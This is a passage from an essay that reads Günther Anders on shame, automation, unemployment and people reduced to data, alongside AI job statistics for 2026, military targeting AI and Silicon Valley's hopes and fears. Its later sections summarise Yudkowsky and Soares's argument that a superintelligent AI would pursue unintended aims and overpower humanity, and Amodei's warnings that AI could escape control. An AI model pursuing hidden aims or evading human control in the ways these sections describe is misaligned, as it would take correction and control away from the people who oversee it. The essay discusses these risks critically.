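Psychologists have since studied how sympathy can weaken as the number of victims grows. Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed from interviews with Hiroshima survivors. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. People seemed to value saving the same number of lives less when more people were dying.

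This fits Anders's claim that concern does not keep pace with numbers, although the participants may simply have been thinking in percentages. In a more famous 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to one named child than to millions of hungry people described in statistics. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand participants, they found no such difference.

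Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne came closest to testing whether the limit is rigid. In experiments published in 2011, they showed people either one child in need or eight. Participants felt less compassion for the eight only if they expected to be asked for money. In another experiment, participants felt less compassion for the eight when told to suppress their emotions, but not when told to let themselves feel. So people seem to hold back some of their sympathy because they fear what it will require of them. Anders's suspicion of laziness was a good guess, and the man with the refrigerator may have been able to think about the city.

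Eight children are far fewer than 200,000 dead, and no one has shown that a person can learn to feel in proportion to a massacre. There is little evidence on longer training. In a 2013 study by Helen Weng and colleagues, 20 people spent half an hour a day for two weeks imagining the suffering of particular people and wishing them well. Afterwards they spent nearly twice as much of their own money to help the victim of an unfair player in a game as 21 people who had practised a different technique. But in 2018 Ute Kreplin and colleagues reviewed meditation experiments and found that gains in compassion depended on weak designs, such as having one of the study's authors teach the course.

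Perhaps people don't need to imagine everyone their actions affect. Anders assumes that people can answer only for what they can picture and feel, but a health official can fight for a vaccine budget using a table of figures. She needs to care about one sick child and then multiply. Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2013) found that this can help ordinary donors too, since people gave more to a group of needy children if they were first asked how much they would give to one of them.

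Art can still make people picture what the figures stand for. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. It changed few minds about policy, according to opinion polls. President Ronald Reagan, who had seen it a month earlier, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Anders, by contrast, had told his readers not to believe in deterrents.

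## The automated factory: people as machine parts, raw material and data

Around 1957 Anders met a man who worked at an automated factory in Marl, a German industrial town. The man had almost nothing to do except watch a small green light. When Anders asked him what he usually did in the evenings, the man said, "Naturally, football," without looking away from the light, and added that twice a week, naturally, he lifted weights.

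In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, the 1980 sequel to his main book, Anders treats such watchers as the workers of the future. They sit alone and concentrate all day on noticing if a green light turns red, which should never happen and hardly ever does. Assembly line workers at least move and have other people beside them, and Anders expects the watchers' descendants to remember the assembly line as the good old days. He calls the watcher a "shepherd of objects", mocking Heidegger, who had called man the shepherd of being.

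Anders thinks the man in Marl played football because his work was too light. People need effort, he argues, and if they can't find it at work, they look for it elsewhere. But Schalke 04, a football club near Marl, grew up among coal miners, whose work was heavy.

He had better grounds for thinking that this kind of watching is hard. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. But watching is probably not worse than working on the assembly line. The sociologist Robert Blauner compared four American industries in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) and found that workers in automated chemical plants felt less alienated than car workers on the line. The chemical workers could move about, set their own pace and feel responsible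 for the whole process. A watcher's job can also matter a great deal, as Petrov's did when his alarm went off.

Anders had to limit his theory of shame when he considered the watcher. A worker on the line can compare his hands with the machine, but some installations already did the work of 50,000 people, and Anders writes that nobody compares himself with that. The watcher therefore no longer feels Promethean shame. In a footnote, Anders goes further and imagines ticket agents who win back jobs from ticket machines and might be ashamed of working less efficiently than the machines did. He admits that he has never met with such shame, that it may not exist, and that he may have to withdraw the theory. He would keep only the claim that the situation is humiliating, whatever people feel. This is a large concession, because he had earlier called T.'s shame unambiguous. His case now depends more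 on what happens to people than on how they feel about machines.

### Three industrial revolutions

Historians often divide industrial revolutions by their sources of energy, such as steam. Anders thought this superficial and proposed three stages of his own:

1. People use machines to make machines. Most products then serve to make other products, and human beings have a place only at the two ends of the chain, as inventors and as users.
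2. People produce needs. Factories turn out more than anyone wants, so another industry, advertising, has to manufacture the wanting.
3. People become able to produce their own destruction. This stage began with the atomic bomb in 1945, and Anders calls it the last because nobody can unlearn how to build one.

Anders illustrates the production of needs with a saying from Molussia, a country he invented, that honest people would pray for their daily hunger instead of their daily bread, so that the baking could go on. He adds that the products themselves now pray for their daily eaters.

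The rule of the third stage is that what can be made must be made. Anders had already found this duty behind human engineering, and he now adds that what has been made must be used. His example from computing is a machine that processes far more data than people could ever use, so they look for questions to fit the answers they already have.

Taken literally, the rule is false. Anders claims that every weapon ever built has been used. No one has dropped a hydrogen bomb on an enemy, so he counts threats as use, which means no weapon could disprove his claim. He also feared that the rule would soon produce cloned human beings. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody has credibly reported a cloned person, and many countries forbid the attempt. Still, the pressure he describes is real. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of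 twin girls, when most of his colleagues thought it far too early to try, and a court sent him to prison.

### People as raw material

The philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Anders thinks events have made this prohibition outdated. A slave owner uses people as a means and so needs them alive and able to work, while someone who treats people as raw material needs only what he can extract from them. Anders dates the change to Auschwitz, where the SS took the hair and gold teeth of the dead. He also remembers American soldiers back from the Pacific who showed him bags of gold teeth from Japanese corpses as though there were nothing to hide.

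He then generalises, arguing that people have come to regard the whole world as a mine and to think that a thing deserves to exist only if somebody can make something out of it. ("What use is the Moon?" they ask in Molussia.) Human beings belong to the world, so the same test applies to them. Anders had warned Klaus Eichmann that a world that had become one machine would have room for people only as parts, raw material or waste.

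In both of Anders's historical examples, contempt for the victims came first and led to the plundering of their bodies. The Nazis did not murder Jews to obtain hair, and Anders himself says elsewhere in the book that the gas ovens made no economic sense. He also notes that American propaganda had portrayed the Japanese as "monkeys" before anyone collected their teeth. To support his argument, he needs a case in which the habit of exploiting things spreads to people whom nobody hates. In 1979 he proposed genetic engineering, but personal data is a better example.

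### How machines merge

A machine runs well only if electricity, materials, repairs and customers arrive as reliably as it works. Its operators therefore organise these things as precisely as the machine itself. This creates a larger machine that depends on its own surroundings in the same way, so the process repeats. Anders calls this the machines' "will to power", which he means metaphorically. Offices and their staff are parts of such a machine as much as motors are. In this sense the number of machines is falling even while every household buys a washing machine, because each becomes part of something bigger. Eventually there would be only one machine, which would include everything.

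This is also why he says that technology has become the subject of history, while human beings are merely "co-historical". He means that technical change now determines the direction of history, and governments of every kind adjust to it. Dries quotes an essay in which Anders gives machines the slogan "without us", because engineers always aim to build a device that works without their help. The best machine would make people and all other machines superfluous. Dries compares this with Karl Marx's account of capital, which also grows by drawing in whatever is around it.

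Anders tested the idea on the blackout of 9 November 1965, when a safety relay tripped at a power station in Ontario and some 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost electricity within minutes. Subway trains stopped in their tunnels and lifts stopped between floors, but cars kept going because they had petrol in their tanks. Anders concluded that merging parts into a whole makes every part depend on every other, so the danger grows with the size of the whole. He thought planners should leave each part an emergency reserve and look for the best size for a system, which may be neither the smallest nor the largest.

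This is sound advice. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. But the advice does not fit the prophecy very well, because if planners can decide how far to connect their machines, people still have some say in where technology goes.

### Too few jobs and too many products

The man in Marl was lucky to have a job. Automation needs only a few people to watch the machines, and Anders expected most people to wait in vain for even that work. He proposed a "workers quotient", the number of people who must work to supply a hundred. If it is four, four people can feed, clothe and entertain a hundred. In industrial countries the quotient is moving towards zero. Anders took an example from the magazine Der Spiegel, a farmer named Groth who raised 2,000 pigs a year by working half an hour a day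 and spent the rest of his time hunting.

Politicians promised both automation and full employment, and Anders called this a logical error. The two conflict only if people want a fixed amount of goods. The number of jobs equals total output divided by output per worker, so if each worker produces twice as much and people buy twice as much, the number of jobs stays the same. This is roughly what has happened since he wrote. American employers had about 90 million people on their payrolls in 1980 and have nearly 160 million today.

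Anders knew this answer and had two replies. The first was that people can only need so much, and he asked what anyone could still want after buying a pen that writes under water. This was a poor guess, since people have gone on to want many more things. His second, more serious reply was that displaced farm workers could once move into factories, but this time workers would have nowhere to go, because automation was reducing jobs in every industry at once. He thought retraining a typesetter for another trade would only postpone the problem. He was wrong about the machines of 1977, which could not nurse a patient or write an advertisement, but his argument becomes much stronger if AI can also do the new jobs that extra demand creates.

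Anders says that people used to work in order to satisfy needs, but once work is scarce, governments and firms create needs in order to provide work. Everyone else's remaining duty is to consume. Television is "the assembly line of leisure", whose pace viewers have to keep up with, and even a surfing holiday is a kind of service to the makers of surfboards. But people without wages can't consume much, so this society would need to pay them for not working. Anders thought the authorities were very unlikely to manage that, and he expected mass unemployment to bring back something like Nazism.

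Anders believed that people put out of work by automation would hate their free time. He imagines "leisure strikes" in Molussia, where the unemployed occupy the automated factories and demand to be let in to work. There is some evidence for this from the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the textile mill closed around 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed men walked more slowly, lost track of time and borrowed fewer books from the library, although they had all day to read. But the men were also poor and had no prospects. Many pensioners cope well without work, presumably because they have an income and nobody thinks less of them for being at home. Anders wrote that sharing the fruits of labour was no longer the question, and that people now had to learn to endure not working. The example of pensioners suggests that people find this easier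 when they receive a share.

### Citizens and users as data

Later readers of Anders have been more interested in people who are watched through their screens. A watcher observes a process, but a smartphone user is also observed. Anders had already made this point about bugging devices, writing that surveillance reverses broadcasting by delivering people's homes to the world.

Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019), in *The obsolescence of politics*, connect this with cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating up or down and measures again. A government could likewise collect data on what its citizens do, adjust prices, reminders or services, and see how people respond, without needing to ask them what they think. The political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed a theory of the state along these lines in 1963, and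 he attributed revolutions largely to failures of intelligence in the governments that fell. On this view, the French king fell largely because he lacked information, and it matters little whether his subjects' complaints were justified.

People join in willingly, so they don't feel controlled. Nosthoff and Maschewski mention that Facebook offered its users about 60 genders. Each additional option looked like more freedom but also gave the company a more exact profile to sell. Nosthoff and Maschewski take from Anders the idea that taking part can become mere playing along.

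Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite the sensor-filled district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto, but Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020 after years of local opposition. They also describe algorithms as limited to yes-or-no choices and unable to handle ambiguity, which is not true of today's language models. Neither problem affects their main point, which is that a feedback system can register a citizen's dissatisfaction but gives her no way to dispute the system's target.

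Fuchs treats the same data as the product of work. In 1956 Anders described the television viewer as a "homeworker" who works at turning himself into a mass consumer and even pays for the equipment. Fuchs calls the social media user a digital homeworker, who writes posts, clicks on links and makes friends while the platform turns the record of this activity into a product for advertisers. It seems a stretch to call this work. Scrolling through holiday photographs takes little effort, and a person can be valuable to a company without working for it, as every shopper is. The comparison fits much better when the records come from someone's job and a company uses them to do that job without her.

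### What a "functional data component" is

Elke Schwarz, in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), writes that the talk about intelligent machines has the human being gradually replaced by a superior proxy and reduced to a functional data component. The phrase sounds vague, but it can have an exact meaning. A person is a functional data component of a system if three things are true:

- The system uses records of what she does.
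- The records affect how well it works.
- It makes no difference that they are hers, since equally informative records from someone else would do.

Suppose that Maria is one of 1,000 people who answer customers' questions for a telephone company. She becomes a component like this:

1. She types answers to customers, and the company stores every conversation.
2. Customers rate her answers from one to five.
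3. Engineers train a language model to predict what the agents would write, and then use the ratings to make it favour the answers customers liked.
4. The model drafts replies for Maria. Whenever she corrects a draft, her correction becomes another training example.
5. After a year she hardly corrects anything. The company lets the model answer most customers by itself, keeps 50 agents to watch for errors, and dismisses Maria.

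Before the model arrived, the company needed Maria to come to work. During the training it needed her answers and her corrections, but afterwards it needs neither. The 50 who remain are in the position of the man in Marl.

Maria could hardly have prevented this alone. If she had refused to let the company use her conversations, the engineers would still have had those of 999 colleagues, and the model would have been practically as good. If all 1,000 had refused, there would have been no model, or at least a much worse one. An individual worker has nothing to bargain with because her data are worth almost nothing without the others'.

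Parts of the example have already happened. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant trained on earlier conversations, especially those of the best agents. *Generative AI at Work* (2025) reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best agents knew. The best agents gained little and received nothing extra for their part in training it. The assistant was there to help agents, though, and the study does not show the company dismissing them.

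Data also differ from the raw material Anders had in mind. A factory uses up its raw material, but copying Maria's answers leaves her as skilled as before. Her skill becomes less scarce, though, because the company can now get it without her. Whether that ruins her or shortens her working week depends on who receives the money the company saves.

### Machines or their owners

Marxist readers think Anders should have said more about that money. Fuchs turns Dawsey's objection into a friendly correction. He reads Anders as a critic of capitalism who did not always say so, and says the world machine is global capitalism. In Maria's case, the telephone company, not the model, stored the conversations, paid the engineers and kept the savings. If the 1,000 agents had owned the company, they could have used the same model to work fewer hours for the same pay.

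Anders had heard this kind of objection for decades and rejected it. In the labour chapter, he argues that the watcher's lack of freedom comes much more from technology than from property relations, and would therefore survive the end of capitalism. Soviet factories used the same assembly lines. He thought that socialist countries without unemployment were only less automated. He even wondered whether a planned economy might leave people fewer loopholes than a disorderly market, though the thought shocked him.

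The Soviet example is a good reply, since Lenin called on Russians in 1918 to study Frederick Taylor's American system of dividing work into timed motions. Workers who officially owned their factory still spent the day repeating one movement. But Soviet leaders were racing to catch up with richer and better-armed countries, so rivalry could explain the borrowing just as well as technology does. The Swedish company Volvo, which faced less of that pressure, opened a car factory in Kalmar in 1974 where teams replaced the conventional assembly line. It closed the factory twenty years later, when it had more plants than its sales required. People can organise the same technology differently, but it is hard to keep doing so while competitors do not.

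Anders does pay some attention to the owners. He says firms cut jobs for profit, and he accuses American arms makers of inventing figures about Soviet weapons to create demand. Nosthoff and Maschewski cite such passages to defend him against the charge that he thought technology determines everything. This defence is only half convincing, because he also calls automation inexorable and says the merging of the machines can no longer fail.

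The dispute is easier to resolve if we consider the task and the income separately. A model that answers customers well makes Maria's task unnecessary under any owner, and a workers' cooperative that kept her typing would only be pretending that it needed her work. Anders is right about that, but her income and her say afterwards depend on ownership and law, as Fuchs rightly argues. Anders himself wanted workers to act on such matters. Dries recalls his proposal for a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make things whose effects they could not foresee. Hollywood's screenwriters did something similar in 2023, when they struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios cannot make them use it.

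### Jobs in late 2026

Anders expected unemployment that would make the crisis of the 1930s look like child's play. According to HRD America, the American unemployment rate in November 2026 was 4.0 per cent. His forecast has not come true, though the effects of AI have begun to appear in the figures.

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month. They also estimate that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022.

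The layoff count and the construction figure measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count includes only cuts that a company attributed to AI, so it misses jobs that companies quietly left unfilled. A company may also blame AI because that sounds better than falling sales. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its usual trend, and those jobs last only until the buildings are finished. Lichtenberg also gives a more useful number. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

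The number of planned job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total cuts, but only 1,265 in October, which does not look like a steady advance of automation. Total US employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that figure does not show how much of the weakness is due to AI.

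The damage is clearer for particular groups. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August the bank still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but a memo in late October added finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Young people seem to have the most trouble getting hired. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which put employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19 per cent below where it would otherwise be. Older workers who lose such a job may suffer longer. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports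 that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

So far, then, employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. Anders pictured masses of dismissed workers, but a graduate whom nobody hires is not counted in layoffs. She was not replaced at any particular moment, and she may blame herself for not finding work.

The calm may not last. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, so the employment figures are weak evidence of what the technology could do if the rest adopted it. Goldman's Briggs has found that companies tend to wait for a downturn to make the layoffs that automation allows, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank expects firms to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*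 (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites sceptics who think managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Displacing one worker in eleven would still leave the workers quotient far from zero, but that is about as large a share as lost their jobs in a severe recession, and a recovery might not bring those jobs back.

Anders called it Kafkaesque when workers fought for jobs making parts for the most modern machines, since those machines would make workers replaceable again. Today, people in marketing and customer service are at risk of being replaced by the machines in data centres, while the electricians wiring those centres are mostly not at risk yet.

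## Silicon Valley's stories of miracle and horror

The people who build AI and the people who fear it talk mostly about what it will do next. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, a 2019 article in the social theory journal Thesis Eleven, Elke Schwarz calls this talk an "increasingly exaggerated chorus". Some describe human-level AI, which would match people across the range of intellectual tasks, as an "incredible miracle", and others describe it as an "incredible horror". In both accounts, the human being ends up as a data component at best and a relic at worst.

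In 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Dmitrijs Kravcenko, writing for the Stockholm School of Economics in Riga, complains that each new headline or LinkedIn post predicts salvation or collapse more dramatically than the last. He suspects that people are losing faith in being human, which he calls Promethean shame.

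The mixture of awe and fear is weak evidence for that, because it is far older than computers. The New Atlantis' *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience* finds it in Sophocles, who described human beings with the Greek word *deinos*, which means both astonishing and frightening.

### "It does not develop itself"

Schwarz objects more to the passive role these stories give people than to their forecasts. The stories present AI as something nobody can master but that will shape everyone's life. People who accept this can only wait for the miracle or the horror. They have no reason to ask who is paying for the technology, or whether its makers could have refused to build it, so those who make these decisions never have to answer for them.

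In an interview with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, Schwarz objected to the common remark that AI is developing quickly. "It does not develop itself," she said. Companies advance it faster than lawmakers can learn about it, and lawmakers then have to ask the same companies for expertise.

She uses Anders to explain why people find such stories believable. Someone who is ashamed before machines will readily accept that a machine should take over. The Promethean gap also keeps people from picturing what they are making clearly enough to feel responsible for it. The podcast host Christopher Hobson quotes her as saying that with today's AI this gap has become "a steep abyss".

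Her article discusses the responsibilities "we" bear for producing such technologies, but this "we" is too broad. Anders rejected the same word when he told his critics that 99 per cent of people had not made the machines. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not responsible for AI in the way the head of a laboratory is.

Schwarz was more exact in the interview, saying that employees of AI companies have to ask whether their work fits their private values. She recalled that Google's staff walked out in 2018 over a Pentagon contract, but that year's walkout was about sexual harassment. The protest against the contract was a letter signed by about 4,000 employees. About a dozen also resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which supports her remark that times have changed.

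### How a conscience gets out of practice

Schwarz's term "moral atrophy" compares conscience to a muscle that wastes away when technology takes over people's decisions. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, a later article on military AI, describes how this could happen to a soldier who works with a targeting system:

1. The system finds possible targets faster than the soldier could and shows them on a screen.
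2. The screen prompts her to act, much as a red badge on a phone prompts its owner to open a message.
3. She tends not to look for evidence against the computer's suggestion, especially when time is short. The engineer Missy Cummings has studied this tendency, known as automation bias.
4. She rarely has to work out for herself whether an attack would be right, so she never builds up what the military ethicist David Whetham calls "ethical muscle memory".
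5. When the system makes a mistake, she knows too little about the situation to notice and is out of the habit of judging. She may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

Schwarz applies this to the "ethical governor", a program that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed with Patrick Ulam for armed robots. It compares a planned attack with the laws of war and the rules of the mission, then grants or denies permission to fire. If it denies permission, it gives a short reason, such as damage to cultural property, and two operators together can override it. Schwarz points out that the program would not detect if the robot had mistaken a soldier laying down his weapon for one who was still fighting, or if the rules allowed too many civilian deaths.

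She is right about those gaps, but a program that can refuse an attack seems less dangerous than one that proposes targets. The governor makes some attacks harder, because an operator who wants to fire against its advice needs a colleague's agreement, whereas an operator who is given suggested targets will find it easiest to approve them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

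If the officer's account is accurate, Schwarz has described this kind of work very well. The account is weaker evidence of atrophy, though, because the officer could still recognise what was wrong with the procedure. An army can give officers more time by slowing down, but officers who had lost their judgment would have to relearn it.

### Obsolete without disappearing

In a 2026 essay for Political Theology, Schwarz argued that people can become obsolete without disappearing or even losing their jobs. They adjust to the speed and efficiency of their technology until their own capacities seem archaic, above all the capacity to relate to their actions and take responsibility for them. She calls this erosion "philosophical obsolescence". She fears it can lead to something worse, because people who have learned to see others as parts of a system may find it easier to get rid of the parts it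 doesn't need.

This definition separates obsolescence from unemployment. An official could have a secure job and full authority to reject a program's advice, yet be obsolete in Schwarz's sense because she can no longer tell when she should. In the same 2019 issue of Thesis Eleven, Nosthoff and Maschewski were similarly worried that people were losing the ability to arrange their world in any way other than the one their technology suggests.

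This kind of erosion is hard to measure because nobody can count moral insights that failed to occur, whereas researchers could count the growths that doctors found in Polish bowel examinations. *AI as IA* (2025) contains the beginnings of a test, using an imaginary man called Theodore who carries an AI moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice. Nobody would criticise him for letting a trusted adviser handle most of his investments, but someone who makes weighty moral choices this way, and can only repeat the device's reasons afterwards, has failed to develop an important part of himself.

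A hospital or an army could therefore switch the program off and ask its staff to justify a decision. They might do better than Schwarz expects, because people can learn from the explanations a good program gives with its advice.

Schwarz's argument also requires an earlier time when people did better. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) puts the turning point in the 1950s, when cybernetics taught people to see everything, themselves included, as information. She argues that moral philosophers then began to treat ethics as a puzzle with a calculable answer, and armies now calculate how many civilians an attack may kill. But in March 1945, before this turning point, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night and killed about 100,000 people. A commander who has to estimate civilian deaths beforehand may call off an attack that his predecessors would have ordered. Schwarz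 can fairly answer that the commander may also stop thinking once the estimate is below the limit.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known recent version of the miracle story is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he argued that major discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, could then come at least ten times as often.

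Amodei is more careful than Schwarz's word "chorus" suggests. He does not expect AI to transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take time and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. He also dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. (His title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and "grace" is a religious word. According to *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, religious language has long coloured talk about machines that surpass people. A forecast in religious language may still come true.)

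The passage that best supports Schwarz comes near the beginning, where Amodei writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them, while the risks "are not predetermined". Although Amodei co-founded a company to build AI, on this view people are responsible for avoiding its dangers but not for its existence.

In January 2026 he published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. He warned that AI might escape control, help terrorists make biological weapons or let a government seize total power. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei's estimate that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without help. Amodei nevertheless considered it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it much. He thought its creation had probably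 been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or perhaps since people learned to control fire.

His reason is that if one company or country stops, others will carry on. This may be true of each of them acting alone, but it was also true of Maria and her colleagues at the telephone company, who could have prevented the model by refusing together. So "inevitable" here means that companies and governments have not agreed to stop, though they still could.

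Amodei also leaves some questions open. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the second essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies include limits on exporting advanced chips and laws that make AI companies disclose what they know about the dangers.

Amodei is far from alone in telling both stories. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The hopes and fears that Schwarz describes as two parts of a chorus often belong to one person who is very unsure.

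### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are not unsure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the results are good, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system will aim at.
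2. Training of this kind produces aims that the trainers did not intend. Evolution shaped human beings to like energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. An AI much more intelligent than people would rearrange the world to suit its own aims. Very few possible aims would leave room for human beings, who use resources and might interfere.
4. People would lose such a conflict, and they would not get a second try.

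The philosopher William MacAskill objected mainly to the comparison with evolution, because engineers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many situations and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can run these tests only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and that a method that works on those may fail on the first system strong enough to get around it. The main disagreement is probably over whether weaker systems show what stronger ones will be like. If they do, engineers have many chances to correct their mistakes.

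Schwarz's description only partly fits the book. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could not master such a machine, but conclude that people must not build it. The "anyone" in their title refers to the builders. They want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips. They think states should be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a secret data centre by force.

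These stories also draw on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whom Schwarz admires. She quotes his 1960 warning about a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". This warning is the core of the horror story, and Wiener gave it because he wanted engineers to take more responsibility.

### Does fear make people passive?

Anders himself spent decades warning people that they might destroy the world, and he did not think that frightening them would make them passive. According to *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024), the lesson of his warnings is that people have to prevent nuclear war every day, for ever.

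Psychologists have tested this on a smaller scale. *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined the results of 127 articles about messages meant to frighten people into acting, many of them about health. The messages generally worked, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. The study found no conditions under which fear backfired. But stopping a data centre, unlike giving up smoking, takes more than one person. The message most likely to leave people passive is therefore that AI is coming whatever they do, which hopeful writers can convey as easily as frightened ones.

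Fear of AI has produced a good deal of political activity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll the institute published alongside it, 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults wanted superhuman AI to be delayed until it was proven safe or never developed.

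In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to win support for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of dangerous incidents.

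Neither appeal has stopped anyone from building anything so far. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Still, the campaign against nuclear testing also began with appeals, and public fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

Fear can also make people build faster. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, and that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Many who took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously concluded that they should build the machine before someone less careful did. Schwarz describes the same reasoning among arms makers. At an AI conference in Washington in 2024, a panel suggested that responsible powers must acquire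 AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones. One chief executive of a company that specialises in targeting announced, "we're the peace activists!" These people were hardly passive, but they felt that the other side left them no choice.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses institutes that study the dangers of AI of helping the industry spread its speculations. This suspicion may be fair when a company warns of catastrophe while raising money, but it is harder to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are asking for a law that would close the industry's most ambitious projects.

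A milder complaint is that both stories are a distraction. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that talk of runaway machines and faith in perfectly efficient war both draw attention from a more immediate danger, which is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to stop judging for themselves. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the general idea in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The evidence so far suggests that people can worry about both, although the experiments did not test the effect of years of news coverage or ask whom people held responsible.

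### After the theorems

Schwarz called the chorus exaggerated in 2019, which is harder to say now. In her 2026 essay she quotes Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" as an example of what people hope for. AI has since proved several major ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This conjecture about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s. Grba's argument, which still treated general AI largely as science fiction in 2025, is less convincing now.

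Amodei's success with this prediction does not show that the others are right. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can keep trying and learn from each failure. It cannot find out as easily whether a drug is safe in old people or whether a city should build a tram. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

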